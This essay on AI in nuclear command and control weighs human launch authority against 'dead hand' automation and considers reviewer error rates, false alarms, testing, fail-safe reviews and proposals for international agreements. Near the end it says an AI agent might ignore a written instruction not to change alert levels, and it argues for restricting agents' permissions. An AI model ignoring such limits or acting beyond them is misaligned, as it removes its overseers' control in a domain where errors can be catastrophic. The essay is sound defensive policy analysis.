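But a person can be responsible for a decision without having much control over it, as with the Israeli soldiers who reportedly acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system. After a nuclear war, there might also be no court or electorate left to hold a president responsible. Fear of blame probably does little to restrain someone who thinks the capital is about to be destroyed.

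Accountability could have more effect in peacetime, when an official who approves an unreliable warning program, or a contractor who hides a failed test, can lose a career over it. It is a better argument for naming a responsible person at each earlier stage than for relying on the president's approval at the end.

### Reassuring rivals

A government that believes people control its rival's weapons has less reason to fear a software fault. Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. In the Estonia survey, members of the British public thought a mistaken launch was more likely with a computer in charge, although members of parliament did not.

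A commitment to human control only works if the rival believes it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Shanahan points out that an early draft of the US-led declaration on military AI called for human control of nuclear decisions. The published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp still consider the 2024 US-China statement a valuable first step.

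Some leaders may not want to reassure anyone. If automation makes a threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz found with the British public, a leader who wants to frighten an enemy has a reason to give up human control, or to pretend to. The reassurance argument is somewhat logical but has little direct evidence, because nobody has measured how a nuclear-armed government changes its behavior after a rival promises human control.

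### A choice about killing

The moral argument is that humans should make any decision to kill millions of people. Shanahan calls war "the ultimate human endeavor" and says machines cannot replicate moral judgment or emotional awareness. On this view, an automated launch would wrong its victims even if the machine followed its rules, because no person would have considered whether to kill them.

One reply is that the victims gain nothing from a person having made the decision. Suppose human control carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year, and an automated system carried half that. Over 50 years, the risks would be about 4.9% and 2.5%. Anyone who still insisted on human control would have to justify nearly doubling the risk. Nobody has shown that an automated system would be safer, so defenders of human control don't yet face this choice, but they could if the technology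 improves.

Human moral judgment also has weaknesses. People's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect psychologists call "psychic numbing." Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify human blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A president who reads that Option 3 destroys 82% of its targets is still making a human choice, but perhaps without thinking much about the people who live nearby.

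Experiments can show whether a procedure gives anyone a chance to exercise moral judgment, but they can't settle whether the moral argument is right. Seven or eight minutes with a list of prepared options gives very little chance for such judgment.

### The case for an American dead hand

The main opposing argument starts from the shortage of time. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new weapons may soon make it impossible for a president to respond before an attack disables the command system. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take indirect routes, so sensors may detect them late or not at all.

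Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fits and direct the forces to carry it out. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described this as giving AI control over the launch button.

Lowther and McGiffin gave the details five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). A new president would meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each of a wide range of attacks. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president which earlier choice best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a choice and authorize the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each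 step, and a person would step in if they didn't. Lowther and McGiffin oppose using AGI in any part of this system.

Their best point is that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face this decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it, possibly while moving to a bunker. A choice made over several days of study could be better informed, and in a sense more human, than one made in minutes. Manual mode offers most of that benefit without an automatic launch, though a president in a hurry might follow the suggested option too readily.

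Automatic mode is much harder to defend. Perimeter checked for nuclear explosions before it passed on the authority to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to weapons still in flight, so it would automate launch on warning and lack a dead hand's main protection against false alarms. They want satellites and radars to confirm an attack independently, but on Blair's timeline, radar confirmation takes at least ten minutes. If a missile arrives in six, the system might have to launch without that confirmation or respond too late.

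AI also can't analyze data that the sensors never collected. If a stealthy missile goes undetected, faster software won't help.

Requiring the algorithms to agree could also delay the response to a real attack. If five algorithms each independently miss 2% of real attacks, at least one will disagree in about 10% of real attacks. The system would then have to wait for a person, which it was meant to avoid. Algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks would disagree less often, but they would also share more mistakes.

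The president's earlier choices might not fit the situation either. For one missile launched by accident, the closest match could be the response the president chose for a small deliberate attack.

Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI's failures are "numerous", and that a system can't learn nuclear war through repeated practice the way a program can learn the board game Go. They also describe alternatives in which the United States could strike first when intelligence indicated an attack was coming, or station missiles close to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure and push them toward arms control. Either would make a crisis more dangerous if the intelligence was wrong or the rivals responded in kind.

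Their other alternative is a second-strike force that could absorb a surprise attack, including missiles that move by road and rail. They list its drawbacks as many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the arsenal. It would also require rewriting a modernization plan that they put at $494 billion over ten years. But if deterrence failed, many of those Americans would die under the automatic system too, because launching American missiles doesn't stop the ones already on their way. The risk that leaders could die before submarines received any orders is a good reason for tougher communications and clear rules about who takes command, but a weaker reason to launch before anything has exploded.

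AI Frontiers argues that the debate about automatic launch is mostly a distraction, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the decision. The essay adds that none of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military was for AI to make nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, although a military might not publish its most sensitive requests. Perimeter is a partial counterexample to the claim about leaders, since Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack were willing to automate much of the launch process.

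### Human error

If leaders keep the decision, their mistakes remain a danger. AI Frontiers expects AI to make those mistakes more likely by feeding arms races, spreading false information and enabling weapons that shorten warning times. Maneuverable hypersonic gliders, for example, can get closer than ordinary intercontinental missiles before anyone detects them, though they don't fly much faster.

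Shanahan wants people to make launch decisions but writes that humans "will forever remain highly fallible" and expects AI to match or exceed them in more national security work. Keating writes that as systems become more automated, total errors fall but people cause a larger share of them. That share can rise even if people make no more errors than before. If machines make 90 errors and people make 10, people cause 10% of the total. If better machines make only nine and people still make 10, people cause 53%.

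How often people or machines are wrong separately is less important than how often the two together act on a mistake.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a machine's warnings is false and a person reviews every warning. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 warnings, 10 false and 9,990 real. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | False warnings accepted | Real warnings rejected |
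|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Catches 90% of errors | 1 | 0 |
| Catches 20% of errors | 8 | 0 |
| Catches 90% of errors but rejects 5% of real warnings | 1 | About 500 |
| Catches 20% of errors but rejects 5% of real warnings | 8 | About 500 |

A government could truthfully say it had a human in the loop in every row but the first, even though a reviewer who catches 90% of errors lets through 1 false warning in 10,000 and one who catches 20% lets through 8.

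Rejecting real warnings weakens assured retaliation. In the fourth row, the reviewer rejects about 55 real warnings for every false one caught. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if acting on a false warning is more than 55 times as bad as failing to act on a real one. A state that depends on launch on warning might lose its chance to retaliate when it rejects a real warning, and an enemy that knew this might be more willing to attack. A state with submarines safely at sea would lose some missiles in their silos but could still respond later, so it can accept a much more skeptical reviewer.

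Warnings of nuclear attack are far less reliable than this in peacetime, because attacks are rare. If only 1% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example with a single warning channel, 10,000 alarms include 9,900 false alarms and 100 real ones. The reviewer in the fourth row would catch 8,910 of the false alarms and reject five of the real ones. That is a far better trade-off, but 990 false alarms would still get through, so one reviewer is not enough.

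The effect of adding a second reviewer of the same quality depends on the rule for rejecting warnings. With the table's original numbers, if either reviewer can reject a warning, only about 1 in 100,000 warnings is false and gets through, but the reviewers reject nearly 10% of real ones. If both must agree to reject a warning, about 2 in 10,000 are false and get through, and the reviewers reject only 0.25% of real ones. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which they won't if they both read the same AI summary.

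The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment resisted wrong advice roughly 92% of the time, but they had given their own answers before seeing the advice. An officer who sees the machine's answer first could do much worse.

### Why approving the launch isn't enough

A third group of writers supports human control but thinks that requiring a human to approve the launch protects little by itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Keating thinks the behavior of people who work with AI may be a bigger risk than that of the AI itself. The false report about a Chinese ship fits that view, because the commanders who planned to board the ship were relying on a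 mistake that an analyst had already accepted.

AI is already part of this earlier work. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. The commander did not mention AI in his opening remarks to senators that month. The quotation is not evidence that AI has any role in ordering a launch.

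This third position fits the evidence best, but it has no obvious limit, because almost every program in a command center affects what someone believes. If officers had to approve every radar return a filter discarded, they would approve thousands an hour without looking at them.

It would make more sense to concentrate human review on outputs that could change whether the president believes an attack is underway and that nobody could correct in time. This would cover a program that combines satellite and radar data into a single confidence score, but not one that predicts when a cooling pump will fail.

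### What would make control real

Reviewers need evidence that hasn't passed through the software they are checking. Officers could look at some of the raw sensor data and record their own assessment before seeing the software's answer, as the people in the aircraft experiment did. This takes a little more time and more staff, who need enough practice with raw data to understand it.

The uncertainty also has to be visible. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, including language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. A label would have to be specific to be useful, because officers will soon ignore the words "AI-assisted" if they appear on every page. For example, a note that one paragraph rests on a single satellite image from three weeks ago gives officers something to check.

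Officers who doubt a warning need the authority and time to reject it. Their commanders must not punish them for an honest mistake, and the rules must specify what happens if time runs out. Confusion leads to delay if nothing can proceed without approval, but it could lead to escalation if a recommendation proceeds unless someone objects. Requiring approval is safer against false alarms but makes it easier for an enemy to prevent retaliation by disrupting communications.

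People also need to practice disagreeing with the machine. If it is right in every exercise, the staff learn that agreeing with it is always correct. Some exercises should include a convincing false alarm, and others a real attack that looks like a fault, so that officers don't learn to reject every warning. Presidents should take part in some of them. This would take an afternoon of a president's time, making it one of the least demanding safeguards available, though aides may worry about a leak that the president had "failed".

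The safest way to limit an AI agent is to restrict what its accounts and network connections allow it to do. An agent could have permission to search databases and draft reports, but no way to change an alert level, redirect a warning satellite or send a message to the forces. A written instruction not to do these things is weaker protection, because the agent might misunderstand or ignore it. However, an agent with such limits couldn't restore communications by itself during an attack, which is one of the more attractive uses for AI agents.

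The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which software adopted for a safe task gradually moves into more sensitive ones. A maintenance program might first predict when a radar needs repair, then estimate how reliable the radar is today, and eventually affect how much weight officers give to the radar's warnings. Each step looks small, so someone has to review each new role as if the software were a new system.

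A deterrence posture that doesn't need launch on warning would do the most to give humans real control. It would give a president time to ask questions and make it less dangerous to reject a real warning by mistake. To adopt this posture, the United States would need to be confident that its submarines could receive orders after an attack. North Korea, with far fewer weapons, may not have that option.

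### Testing and fail-safe reviews

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a way to test AI before it enters the nuclear enterprise. Testers would measure how often a system produces false statements when given data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch people use the system under realistic conditions, including when those people are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks on the system to see how the software and its operators respond.

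Under the proposal, several defense offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the framework. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would carry it out. DARPA and the AI office would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy Departments coordinate decisions about the arsenal. Strategic Command knows best how it would use the software, but it would be judging tools it wants to adopt, so it makes sense to involve testers who don't report to it.

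Testing would still miss some failures. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command enterprise in a real crisis. Participants in the Federation's roundtable, more than 60 people from government, industry and research, said that testing was lagging behind the search for new uses. Policymakers often didn't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and AI developers often didn't understand nuclear operations. The roundtable report suggests regular meetings between the two groups and a system for reporting incidents, though the reporting system would help only if officers could admit mistakes without ending their careers.

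A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to find ways they could be used accidentally or without authorization. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, Congress required an American review in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. The organization has since held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan to encourage similar reviews.

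A state can conduct a review without another state's agreement, which is a major advantage when arms control talks are going so badly. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. It argues that AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that governments can adequately test the technology and that human judgment remains central to decisions.

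The pace of AI is a problem for this approach. The last American review took about two years, during which companies replaced their leading models several times. A review could set lasting rules, such as which data an officer must see firsthand, and require a shorter test whenever a supplier changes a model. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that publishes nothing can't use the review to reassure anyone.

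### Proposals from late 2026

Two proposals from November 2026 seek agreements between states. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". Perry World House has started a project to find measures that China, different American leaders and other nuclear powers might accept. It doubts that the old two-superpower model of arms control can work for three, and hopes that international interest in AI safety can revive nuclear diplomacy.

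Recent nuclear diplomacy has been discouraging. New START has expired, and the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed final document. Governments also want to keep their options open while a technology is new, and private companies control much of its development.

Perry World House considers these obstacles real but often overstated. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years. It also argues that governments could refer to commercial standards and tests without revealing secrets, because these are partly public. The first claim may be true of nuclear command systems, which need strict certification, but it is less convincing for the office chatbots around them, which have spread much faster.

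A modest agreement might commit each side to show officers unprocessed sensor data before they see any AI assessment, and to bar AI agents from changing alert levels. Neither side could easily check that the other had complied. But unlike a limit on missiles, these rules would make a state safer from its own false alarms even if its rival cheated.
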